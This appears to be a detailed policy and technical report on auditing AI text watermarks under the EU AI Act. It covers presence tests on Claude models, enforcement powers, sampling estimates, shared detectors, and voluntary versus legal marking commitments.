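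The tests found no watermark in text from GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and no developer had claimed to watermark these models. After Google began marking text in the Gemini app and website, Gloaguen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API and again found no watermark. This result matched what Google said at the time, but it is too old to show whether Google marks API text today. The researchers did not test the website, where they would have had to collect the answers by hand.

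### Ten attempts on Claude

Gloaguen and colleagues knew which open models carried a watermark because they had added it. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined what the test can establish about a commercial model whose settings are secret. Anthropic had stated that Claude Fable 5.1, released in late August, carried a version of SynthID-Text, but had not disclosed how many preceding tokens the watermark depends on, how many keys it uses or how it treats repeated contexts.

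In September Desyatirikov tested Fable for a watermark in ten configurations. The contexts included a digit repeated 6, 12 or 24 times, and nonsense such as "zorp blen kwid tral". In one configuration Fable first had to write about 150 words on bicycle gears, in case the watermark only started in longer answers. The test detected no watermark in any configuration, though one run was uninformative because Fable chose "pears" in 612 of 628 answers.

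Neither small samples nor low entropy in Fable's choices explains this. Desyatirikov collected only 5 to 13 answers per combination, but on a marked open model, Qwen2.5-3B, the test succeeded in 28 of 30 trials with a single answer each. Fable's choices had 0.6 to 0.95 bits of entropy where Desyatirikov measured it, and the test still detected the mark in Qwen2.5-3B in 93% of trials at 0.26 bits.

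### A working watermark that the test misses

Within a single answer, SynthID-Text normally marks a context only the first time it appears. The standard open-source version starts every answer with an empty list of past contexts. Desyatirikov added contexts from the prompt to that list. A developer might have a good reason to do the same, since it avoids marking passages the model copies from the user.

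The change stops the test from detecting the watermark. The prompt contains "3333", so when the model copies it, the software treats the context as already used and doesn't mark the choice that the test measures. Collecting more answers therefore wouldn't help. On Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unmarked model, although the watermark still worked on newly written text.

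The test can also miss a weak watermark. With a single tournament round, it flagged the open model in 7% of trials at 100 answers per combination and in only 13% at 1,000. With two rounds, ten answers were enough in every trial. The threshold for flagging a model depends on how much its preferences vary between opening phrases, and this variation doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### Ordinary preferences that look like a watermark

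Desyatirikov first tried to repair the test by describing the run of digits instead of including it in the prompt, for example by asking for twelve copies of the digit 3. This version detected the watermark again, but it also flagged the unmarked Qwen model. Naming a digit in the instruction had made the model associate digits with fruits, an effect twelve times stronger than under the original wording.

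Another version asked the model for two lines in one answer, then compared the second line's fruit between answers where the number repeated and answers where it changed. It worked perfectly on the open model. On Claude, it flagged Fable but also Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was not yet watermarking. Neither Claude model ever chose the same fruit twice in an answer, and the request influenced even the first choice. Fable began with bananas in 42% of answers when the two numbers had to match and in 13% when they had to differ.

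Other kinds of outside audit have the same problem. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a test of whether a model has memorised particular training documents. When the researchers asked two Claude models to continue a document without giving them the preceding text, more than 90% of the replies were in the voice of an assistant. The scores mostly measured this change of format, so the researchers did not count them as evidence about memorisation.

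### A shift on Fable and a control that undermines it

In the final design, the prompt shows a forty-digit number with a space after every digit. The nine versions of the prompt differ only in the number's last digit. The model has to write the number without spaces and then choose among plums, limes, dates and kiwis. The unspaced number first appears in the answer, so a list of contexts from the prompt can't hide the watermark.

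Desyatirikov set the criteria for a detection before collecting the data. They required a p-value below 0.01 for Fable and above 0.05 for Haiku 4.5, enough variety in the answers, and refusals that did not cluster on particular numbers. Desyatirikov later added Sonnet 5, which was also unmarked at the time, as another control.

Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time when the number ended in 1 or 2, but 19% to 24% of the time when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. After adjusting for the opening phrase, the gap between the highest and lowest shares was 0.57 for Fable, compared with 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5. The planned p-value for Fable was 0.0005, but it was 0.055 with an alternative estimate of the noise taken from the original test.

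The result was still inconclusive under the rules. Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. Missing answers alone can create a pattern. If half of 100 answers name kiwis and a filter removes 30 of the others, kiwis make up 71% of what remains. The filter seems to have reacted to the prompt rather than the fruit, and combinations with few refusals showed a similar shift of 0.55. But these checks were not in the plan, so Desyatirikov rightly did not use them to change the verdict.

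A more serious doubt came from a later control, in which Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, showed a shift of 0.59 on the same task without a watermark, slightly more than Fable. With the watermark switched on, the shift was 0.86. The size of Fable's shift and its low p-value are therefore not enough to show that a watermark caused it.

Fable's shift almost disappeared when the prompt contained the compact number, but the unmarked Qwen model's shift also fell, to 0.10. The drop therefore doesn't show that Fable has a watermark that skips contexts from the prompt, although such a watermark could also cause it.

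### Before and after Anthropic marked Sonnet 5

Anthropic then extended its watermark to older models, which allowed a better comparison. On 8 November, Desyatirikov repeated the test with the same prompts on Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and added two newer models that had been watermarked since release.

| Model | Date of test | Text watermark | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 |
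| Claude Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November | Probably not | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Local test | No | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B with SynthID-Text | Local test | Yes | 0.86 |

The best evidence in the audit is the change in Sonnet 5 between September and November. Refusals can't explain it, because none of the four models refused a request in November. The digits that raised or lowered the share of kiwis on Sonnet 5 were much the same as on Fable, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations with Fable were 0.78 and 0.89 for the two newer models. We would expect these similarities if Anthropic uses the same key for all four models. A natural quirk of Fable's can't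 explain why Sonnet 5 acquired the same pattern.

The evidence is still inconclusive. Only Sonnet 5.5 met the detection rule, out of four models tested. Sonnet 5's p-value in the planned test was 0.016, which narrowly missed the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it changed anything else about the model.

Desyatirikov was puzzled to find no watermark in Haiku 4.5's text, having understood Anthropic's support page to list the model as marked. On both 10 and 13 November, Anthropic's table gave Sonnet 5 three ticks, two for text watermarks and one for file credentials, but gave Haiku 4.5 only one, probably for credentials. By 3 December Haiku 4.5 had all three ticks, along with the warning about non-default settings, which had not applied to it in November. If the single tick was for credentials, Haiku 4.5 was still an unmarked control in November, and the test correctly found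 no watermark.

### What a null or a positive result can show

A regulator would probably have been wrong to treat the ten failed attempts in September as proof that Fable's text carried no watermark. A null result rules out only the kinds of watermark that the test can detect, and the test could miss one that changes its key with every request, for example. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes a theoretical scheme by Christ and colleagues whose output nobody without the key could feasibly tell from unmarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues consider it not yet practical, but if a company made it work, every presence test would come back negative, even if the company had an excellent detector. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) introduces another presence test, Water-Probe, and a watermark designed to be harder to identify but somewhat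 less robust.

The transparency code also requires no watermark in free-form text below 200 tokens. Most of the test answers consist of a short phrase, a number and a fruit, so a null result does not show non-compliance.

A positive result can come from the model's normal output patterns, missing answers or another change to the service. Even a result caused by a watermark would not show how often the developer's detector finds the mark in ordinary or edited text, which is what Article 50(2) is about. It also would not reveal all the settings that Nemecek and colleagues want auditors to examine, such as the entropy level below which the watermark switches off. Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to its detector, which could establish whether Fable's answers carry a mark.

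### Controls for an outside audit

Desyatirikov recommends eight checks before anyone treats a result as evidence about a commercial model:

- Try the complete procedure on an open model with a known watermark, using the same prompts and sample size.
- Include unmarked models from the same family as the one under test.
- Check that the model is uncertain within each combination. One list of fruits looked balanced overall, but Fable typically chose the same word 80% of the time within a combination.
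- Work out how the model splits the context into tokens. Claude appears to group digits in threes, while Qwen treats each one separately.
- State what the test assumes about keys, context length and the handling of prompts.
- Report refusals and unusable answers for each context.
- Make sure the wording of the prompt doesn't itself change the model's choice, as it did in the two-line version.
- Look at the pattern across all contexts. In one follow-up, numbers that began with 111 produced most of the shift.

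The November results suggest that a stronger control would be to compare the same model with and without its watermark. Outsiders can rarely do this, and for Claude it is now almost impossible because Anthropic lists all 19 models as marked. Haiku 4.5 may be an exception, because if it was still unmarked in November, a new run with the same prompts should show a shift from the November results.

OpenAI's products offer more opportunities for testing, since API customers can switch the watermark on and off for some models. For ChatGPT, sending the same prompts from inside and outside the EU might show whether the EU-only watermark has reached users, if both groups get the same model. OpenAI's textGrain also favors certain tokens based on the preceding ones, so a similar test could work, but the entropy budget may keep this effect too weak to detect.

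## How regulators can verify marking and enforce the rules

An authority can order the developer to provide access and explanations, and can fine it for false answers, so it doesn't have to infer a watermark from the model's outputs alone. Which authority has these powers depends largely on who developed the model.

### Who supervises whom

The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first group covers systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems.

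| System or activity | Who enforces Article 50 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A travel chatbot that another firm builds on OpenAI's API | National authority |
| A chatbot that a hosting company builds on a downloaded DeepSeek model | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large platform, whoever developed the model | AI Office |
| A magazine that publishes AI-written text | National authority |
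| A deepfake that a developer makes with its own chatbot | AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

As exceptions, other authorities still supervise systems in certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts, even if one company developed everything.

The AI Office is responsible for checking ChatGPT's watermark. A reader of WH Partners' *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, could conclude that a national authority does this, because the briefing assigns most of the Act to national authorities and general-purpose models to the Commission.

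Microsoft's Copilot could change supervisors just because Microsoft replaced the model behind it. On a literal reading of the rules, the AI Office supervises Copilot when it runs on Microsoft's own model, and a national authority supervises it when it runs on OpenAI's. This split would not apply if Copilot counts as part of Bing, which the EU designated as a very large search engine in 2023.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules can't investigate by itself, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that identifies the company, the facts and the provision at issue. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

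### What the authorities can demand

The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a national market surveillance authority, along with some that the amendment spells out. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* reproduces the list. The AI Office can:

- ask for information, either by a simple request, which the company may decline, or by a decision, which it may not;
- order the company to give access to its AI system and explain it;
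- order it to keep data and documents;
- inspect it remotely or on site, question staff, copy records and seal premises;
- appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

The AI Office can fine a company for misleading it, even in an answer to a simple request, so a private answer to the AI Office is better evidence than a public help page. If OpenAI tells the AI Office which text counts as "eligible" for its watermark, it takes a legal risk that it doesn't take when it tells its customers.

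On-site inspections cover only premises in the EU, but most of the largest developers are American and may run their detectors elsewhere. For marking, the power to order access to a system is probably more useful than the power to enter an office. The Act doesn't mention watermark keys. An order for access could plausibly include them, but a company would object that a leaked key allows forgeries. The AI Office can test most things without the key.

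The EU's 2019 general market surveillance regulation also lets authorities collect evidence by acquiring product samples under a cover identity. Article 74(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets national authorities do this remotely. For a chatbot, an inspector can presumably open an ordinary account and ask it questions, so the company can't prepare special answers.

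If the AI Office finds a breach, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then order the company to correct the problem within a reasonable period. The company can instead offer commitments during the proceedings, such as extending its watermark to another product by a certain date. The AI Office may make these commitments binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments or gave incomplete information. In serious cases, an authority can restrict a system or withdraw it from the market.

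### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two.

| Company | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI developer | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
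| A media company with 2,000 employees | €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| The small travel chatbot firm | €4 million | €120,000 | €120,000 |

These are upper limits, and the actual fine must be proportionate. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. The daily limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Taken literally, 5% of annual turnover would be €1 billion a day for the large developer, so the limit presumably refers to average daily turnover. That would be about €2.7 million a day, and after 219 days the total would exceed the largest possible fine for the original breach. A company therefore could not count on paying a single fine to keep its watermark off.

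### Enforcement to date

The AI Office's first known enforcement steps concern other parts of the Act. Its formal requests of 24 August, which Mätzler describes, dealt with copyright. Its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats that episode as the first real test of the rules.

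There is no public sign so far of an investigation or fine under Article 50. This is weak evidence that there is none, because the AI Office must notify the company when it opens an investigation but must publish only its later decisions. A fine would also be surprising this early, since the grace period for older systems ended only days ago.

Any person or company can use an AI Office tool to report a suspected breach in a system the office supervises, according to 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news outlet. Whistleblowers have a separate channel, and they may be the only people able to reveal that a company has quietly turned off its watermark for part of its output.

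National enforcement is less advanced. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. More have probably done so in the nine months since. In countries without a working authority, nobody is checking whether the travel chatbot follows the rules.

Poland has made progress. Most of its AI law took effect on 11 August. Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reports that a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence will be the national market surveillance authority, with staff support from the digital ministry. The newspaper's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reports that the commission's head, Pamela Krzypkowska, was already receiving complaints by the end of September. The commission's website, Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa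 Sztucznej Inteligencji, now has pages for complaints and for companies that want an individual opinion.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Polish ministry announced that its AI office began work on 28 October. The report calls the office the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU, though this depends heavily on what counts as fully established. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and impose fines. None of the reports mentions a case about marking.

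### Estimating how much output carries a mark

A developer that claims to mark all its text makes a claim about millions of answers. An authority can test it with a sample, much as a tax office checks a few invoices and not all of them. For text, the procedure could look like this:

1. Decide which output the duty covers. Source code, translations and very short answers would only dilute the result.
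2. Collect answers through ordinary accounts, from each product, model and language, and at different settings. Use a different prompt each time, because repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence.
3. Add controls, which are texts whose status the authority already knows. Some must carry the developer's mark and others must not.
4. Remove all labels, shuffle the texts and run them through the detector.
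5. Calculate the share marked separately for each product, language and type of text.

The share of flagged texts is not itself the answer, since the detector misses some marked texts and flags some unmarked ones. Let *c* be the share of the output that carries a mark, *β* the detection rate, *α* the false-positive rate and *f* the share of texts that the detector flags. Flags come from marked texts that the detector catches and from unmarked texts that it flags by mistake:

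*f* = *cβ* + (1 − *c*)*α*

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*f* − *α*) / (*β* − *α*)

Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate is OpenAI's 80% for 200-token passages. If the detector flags 40.5% of the sample, then *c*, the share of output that carries a mark, is (40.5 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 0.5.

The precision depends on the sample size. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 40% or 60%. With 1,000 texts, the margin is about 4 points.

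A larger sample doesn't help if the detection rate is wrong. If the detector catches only 40.5% of marked texts of this kind, the same result would mean that all the output is marked. Such a low rate is realistic, since Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% of marked 200-token passages with SynthID-Text. The authority therefore has to measure the rate itself, using texts it knows are marked and that match the sample in length, language and type, rather than rely on a company's announcement.

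Customers can switch the watermark on and off for supported models in OpenAI's API, so an authority could easily generate watermarked and unwatermarked controls itself. For ChatGPT or Claude, it would need the developer's help.

The false-positive rate matters most when few texts carry a mark. If the detector flags 2% of a sample, a false-positive rate of 1% implies that just over 1% of the output is marked, while a rate of 2% implies that none is. To confirm a rate of about 1%, the authority needs at least several hundred unmarked controls. Even if the detector flags none of 300 controls, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%.

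### Why the results should stay separate

Different parts of a service can produce similar numbers for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, the authority collects 400 texts from each of four sources and has measured a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Source | Flagged | Detection rate on known marked text | Estimated share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers in English | 317 (79%) | 80% | 99% |
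| Chatbot answers in Polish | 241 (60%) | 61% | 99% |
| Mathematical explanations | 100 (25%) | 50% | 49% |
| API text at default settings | 5 (1%) | 80% | 0% |

Pooling all 1,600 texts and assuming an 80% detection rate for every source would give an estimate of 51%, which would be wrong for all four.

The developer marks nearly all its Polish answers, but the detector is less reliable in Polish and finds a smaller share of them than it does in English. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven detection, so a company that publishes results only in English leaves most of the EU's official languages untested.

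In mathematics, the developer seems to mark only half the text, possibly because it switches the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. The authority could ask the developer what rule decides this and whether better marking is technically feasible. The API result may not be a breach, because the duty normally falls on the customers who build products with the text.

The authority can use the same samples to test robustness. It shortens or lightly edits texts known to be marked, using a standard method, and measures the detection rate again. It should report this result separately too, because otherwise a watermark that works only on unedited text will look like a failure to mark the text at all.

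An inspector can count the images and files that have a valid Content Credential, but still needs the formula for the watermark in the pixels.

### What twenty texts can show

An authority can check whether a service marks its output at all without collecting hundreds of texts. Suppose it collects long answers to 20 different questions and runs them through a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If the service adds no mark, the chance of no flags is 81.8%, of one flag 16.5%, and of two 1.6%. Three or more flags would therefore occur by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 such tests.

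If the service marks everything and the detector catches 80%, the authority should expect about 16 flags. Even at the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured, the chance of getting at least three flags would be above 99%. Fewer than three would be a good reason to investigate.

The quick test is much worse at finding partial marking. If a tenth of the answers carry a mark, a sample of 20 texts produces three or more flags only about a quarter of the time, even if the detector catches 80% of marked texts. An authority that sees three flags also can't tell whether the service marks 30% of its output or all of it. It should therefore use the small sample only to decide whether to collect a large one.

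It also can't determine who wrote a particular text. The authority already knows that the service produced the 20 answers and checks only whether they are marked. A teacher with one essay doesn't know its source and still faces the false alarms described earlier.

### Relying on the developer's own detector

For text, all these calculations depend on a detector that belongs to the company under investigation. Nemecek and colleagues object that the same company calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. A person whom the detector wrongly links to a model can challenge the finding only by using the same detector.

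A detector could also pass the test for the wrong reasons. A lenient threshold would flag more marked texts, but the authority would notice because it would also flag more of the unmarked controls. A detector that responded to the general style of AI writing rather than to the mark would be harder to catch, since it would not flag controls written by people. The authority should therefore include text from other companies' models among its unmarked controls.

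A less obvious difficulty is that a developer that stores its users' chats could recognise a submitted answer by looking it up, even if the answer had no watermark. The code permits logging only as a supplement, so this would not count as a watermark. Nothing suggests that any developer does this, but an authority that sends its samples to the developer's server can't rule it out from the results alone. The authority could ask for a copy of the detector and run it on its own computers, where the detector would have no access to the logs. The authority would also have to keep that copy, because the developer may change its detector after the test.

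A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how strongly a watermark was detected. Two watermarks can both get 20 flags out of 20, even if one scores far above the threshold and the other just above it. The second would probably fail first when someone edits the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing detectors already calculate a score, and that the developer chooses to show only the verdict.

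### Evidence the developer could supply

Nemecek and colleagues propose that developers disclose their watermark's configuration: which version they run, how strong it is, whether they switch it off when the model has little choice of wording, and how much output of each type this leaves unmarked. They argue that disclosing this would neither reveal the key nor make the mark easier to remove. This seems the least burdensome remedy, and it would immediately explain the mathematical result in the invented example. The disclosure would still be only the company's own account, but if the AI Office requested it and then compared it with samples, a company that gave a false description would risk being found out and fined.

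They also ask for matched outputs, which are answers with and without the watermark, to settle the dispute about quality. These outputs would also give an authority the two sets of controls that the formula needs. The authority should choose the prompts, because a company could select subjects on which detection works well.

With both kinds of evidence, an authority could estimate how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's text is marked, but it still couldn't verify a company's claim that its marks don't identify users.

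### Audits and common tests

Verifying that claim requires an auditor with access to the secret keys. Nemecek and colleagues note that such audits are common in other security-critical fields, though no accredited body yet conducts them for watermarks. They also want people to be able to dispute a detector's result without relying solely on the developer.

The AI Office's power to appoint independent experts partly fills this gap, because the office could commission an audit of one company without waiting for an accreditation scheme. Accreditation would still help, because the AI Office might otherwise set different requirements for each audit, and national authorities would have no common list of competent auditors. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but the office may lack specialists in watermarking.

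An audit can also become outdated quickly, because a company could change its keys or configuration the following week. The company would have to record such changes, and the auditor would need to compare that record with fresh samples from time to time.

Auditors and authorities also lack a common test. Existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false-positive rates, so the same watermark can pass one and fail another. Nemecek and colleagues want a protocol that reports results by language and type of content. NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidance on marking synthetic content, but Nemecek and colleagues don't consider it specific enough to run as a test.

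The Commission has less power to impose a testing protocol than it did. The Digital Omnibus removed its power to give a code of practice general validity. The Commission may still adopt common rules if it considers the code inadequate, but it found the present code adequate in July. For now, a common test would have to come from the standards bodies, the signatories' task force or the AI Office's own practice. The AI Office may be the quickest source, because if it published the test it uses in its first investigation, other companies would have a strong reason to run that test on their own systems.

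### One detector for several companies

A reader who finds a text online usually doesn't know which company's detector to try. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that developers keep their own watermarks and keys but answer queries in a common format that includes a score and error rates. The code requires something similar by February 2027. A common format would save time, but false alarms would still accumulate if someone had to search a hundred detectors, as in Hof's example of a hundred hosts of one DeepSeek model.

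*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a single watermark for all participating companies. Adopting the same method isn't enough, because models divide text into tokens differently. One model treats "watermark" as a single token, another as "water" and "mark", and a third as "wat", "erm" and "ark". A detector built for one division looks up the wrong numbers when it checks text from a model that uses another, and Wang and Li found that most of the signal is then lost.

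ByteMark instead uses bytes, the units in which computers store text. In ordinary English each letter is one byte, whichever model wrote it. The method works as follows:

1. A shared key and the last few bytes of the text give every possible next byte a random-looking score between 0 and 1.
2. The software scores each candidate token by averaging the scores of its bytes. In a simplified version that scores each letter as favoured or not, "tea" would score two thirds if the key favoured "t" and "a" but not "e".
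3. It raises the probability of the highest-scoring candidates and draws the next token.
4. The detector recalculates the byte scores from the text and the key, and checks whether their average is unusually high.

In unmarked text the average should be 0.5. For *m* different combinations of a byte and its context, the test statistic is

*z* = √(12*m*) × (average − 0.5)

A text of 150 words has roughly 900 bytes. If all the combinations are different, an average above about 0.522 would occur by chance only 1% of the time. An authority could calculate this threshold itself instead of accepting one that a developer had chosen. The detector still works when one participating model rewrites another's text, because the second model adds the same mark.

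The proposal raises the probabilities of certain words, as the green lists described earlier do, so it is not distortion-free and the objections about quality would be more justified. Wang and Li outline a possible extension that would use a tournament similar to SynthID's.

Sharing the key is riskier still, because every participating company would hold it, including small firms that host a downloaded model, and a leak at one would compromise the mark for all. The mark would also no longer show which company's model wrote a text. That hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether AI was involved, but it matters more to a company falsely accused of generating a libel. An authority could still test each company separately, because it knows where it collected its samples.

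### Publishing one key and keeping the other

Developers keep text detectors private partly because a public one can help people remove a mark or forge it on text the model didn't generate. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, examined how much a public detector adds to the risks that exist without one. The team, from Meta and the University of Maryland, includes two of TextSeal2's developers.

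Researchers found that the risk of making a detector public depends on how much it reveals. Detailed scores help an attacker far more than a yes-or-no answer does. Forgery is a greater concern than removal. A public detector makes only a limited difference to removal, because people can already strip a mark by rewriting the text.

One watermarking scheme uses two keys. For each token, the software picks one of them at random, with equal probability. The company publishes a detector for the first key and keeps the second key secret. Anyone can check a text for the public half of the signal, while the company or an authority can check both halves.

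The private key also helps to reveal tampering. In an untouched text, the two halves of the mark should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to guide changes can see only the public half and tends to make the halves unequal. Milis and colleagues test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In their experiments, this caught most of the forgeries made using the public detector. The additional test doubles the false-alarm rate on unmarked text, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

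The public detector is less accurate than the private one because it can use only half the signal. In the simplified detector from the section on text watermarks, the average score of marked text would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The detector would then catch 18% of marked texts instead of 69% at 200 tokens, and 37% instead of 95% at 400 tokens. Real schemes have stronger signals, but the public detector will always need longer texts than the private one.

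A more ambitious alternative is to use cryptographic marks that anyone can verify but only the holder of a private key can create. Milis and colleagues conclude that no such method is yet fast, publicly verifiable and able to survive editing all at once.

Their results also complicate Nemecek and colleagues' request for a detector that reports scores. Giving everyone the scores would create the larger risk, but authorities and accredited researchers could receive them while the public gets a yes or no. If a company also published the detector's code, an authority could run the public half on its own computers and set the threshold itself. It would need the company's cooperation only to check the private half.

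## Whether voluntary commitments can replace legal duties

Checking marks costs an authority staff, money and technical skill. None of this would be necessary if developers marked their output anyway, because they had promised to or because it suited them. But a promise can take the place of Article 50(2) only if it does the same job. That requires five things, and the law itself doesn't fully supply all of them:

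| Condition | What it means for marking | What Article 50 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that would rather not mark their output do so too | Every provider that offers a generative system in the EU |
| A fixed standard | A company can't decide afterwards what counts as success | Four required qualities, but no minimum detection rate |
| Outside checking | Someone other than the company can find out whether the marks work | Authorities can order access, while the public can check little text |
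| A cost for breach | Breaking the promise costs more than keeping it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Persistence | Marking continues when it starts to cost the company customers | The duty lasts until legislators change it, though they did delay it for older systems |

Persistence is the hardest quality of a voluntary commitment to observe. If a company has kept a promise only while doing so had no downside, its record doesn't show what it will do once customers complain.

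### The case for each approach

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) are critical of voluntary action in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but they put the case for it well. Companies can try out different methods, pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk, and use one approach in countries with very different laws. OpenAI used this freedom in 2024 when it put marks for images and audio ahead of marks for text. It explained in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that images and audio are widely seen as riskier. A law that covers every medium from the same date does not let companies set such priorities.

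Critics of voluntary commitments argue that they mostly bind companies that would have behaved well anyway. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, argues that without oversight companies set their own standards for compliance. Paul Scharre, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called voluntary commitments "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding rules. Wang and colleagues add that some measures only work if many companies take them together, which a voluntary scheme is less likely to achieve.

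The European Commission combines legal duties with voluntary commitments. The AI Act sets out who must mark content and the penalties for a breach, while a voluntary code supplies technical detail that experts can revise more easily than a statute. This arrangement is attractive because a company that leaves the code is still bound by the Act. OpenAI backed the transparency code in June 2026, almost four months before it announced a text watermark.

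### Google marked text early and others waited

Google's watermarking of text is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Google announced in May 2024 that it could apply its SynthID watermark to text, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, and was marking text in Gemini that year. EU legislators had already settled the AI Act, so Google may have been preparing for it, but the marking duty was more than two years away.

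Developers can have their own reasons to mark output. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that models can get worse when they learn from AI-generated content, so developers benefit from being able to recognise it when they collect training data. But providers also want to offer customers content without signs of AI, and only 38% of the image generators in the group's 2025 audit had adequate marks.

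Google's example did not spread far by itself. In a late 2025 comparison of five Western developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found text marking at Google but none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI, and recorded that OpenAI was still looking for alternatives. It also credited three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), citing a 2025 national standard that makes labels compulsory. That credit seems to be based on the rule rather than on product tests, so it is weak evidence about Chinese practice. The Western results are more informative about voluntary adoption, because Google's method had been public for about a year, with free code, and the institute found no sign that any of the other four had put it into a product.

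Anthropic adopted a version of that method in August 2026, citing compliance with the AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* notes that the company first disclosed the change in a help-centre update, and takes this as a sign of compliance rather than a new feature. Google's voluntary work gave Anthropic a tested method, but Anthropic didn't use it until it faced a legal duty.

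### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI offers a closer test, because it had a working text watermark, chose not to release one, and later changed its mind.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had debated a watermark for ChatGPT's text internally for roughly two years and had had it ready for about one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) reproduces parts of the article. One insider said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". Employees had wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users. The method was reportedly 99.9% effective, but that figure is hard to interpret without the text length and false-positive rate.

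On 4 August 2024, OpenAI explained its reservations about watermarking ChatGPT's text. It said the watermark coped well with local changes such as paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. The last method works if the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, because the deletion changes the context of every word. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. At ChatGPT's scale, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms, so the company was exploring signed metadata for text, which produces none.

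OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Willison concludes that watermarking is ineffective and a competitive disadvantage while users can switch to an unmarked model.

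The risk of losing users can stop companies from being the first to mark their text. Suppose two chatbots have the same number of users, and a company that marks its text alone loses 5% of its users to the other. If both mark their text, or neither does, nobody switches. Each company then does better by leaving its text unmarked, whatever the other does, even if both would like all AI text to be marked. A legal duty on both companies removes the disadvantage of going first. The 5% figure is invented, and the real loss may be smaller than surveys suggest, because people who say they would use a product less don't always do so. Google also marked Gemini's text without waiting for its rivals, so the risk of losing users doesn't deter every company.

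In October 2026 OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, "to comply with the EU AI Act", as OpenAI put it in a one-line update. The objections of 2024 had not gone away. Moderate rewording still hid the mark from OpenAI's detector in most cases, and a new method doesn't protect non-native speakers from suspicion either. The legal duty had changed, but so had several other things:

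| Possible reason for the launch | What supports it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
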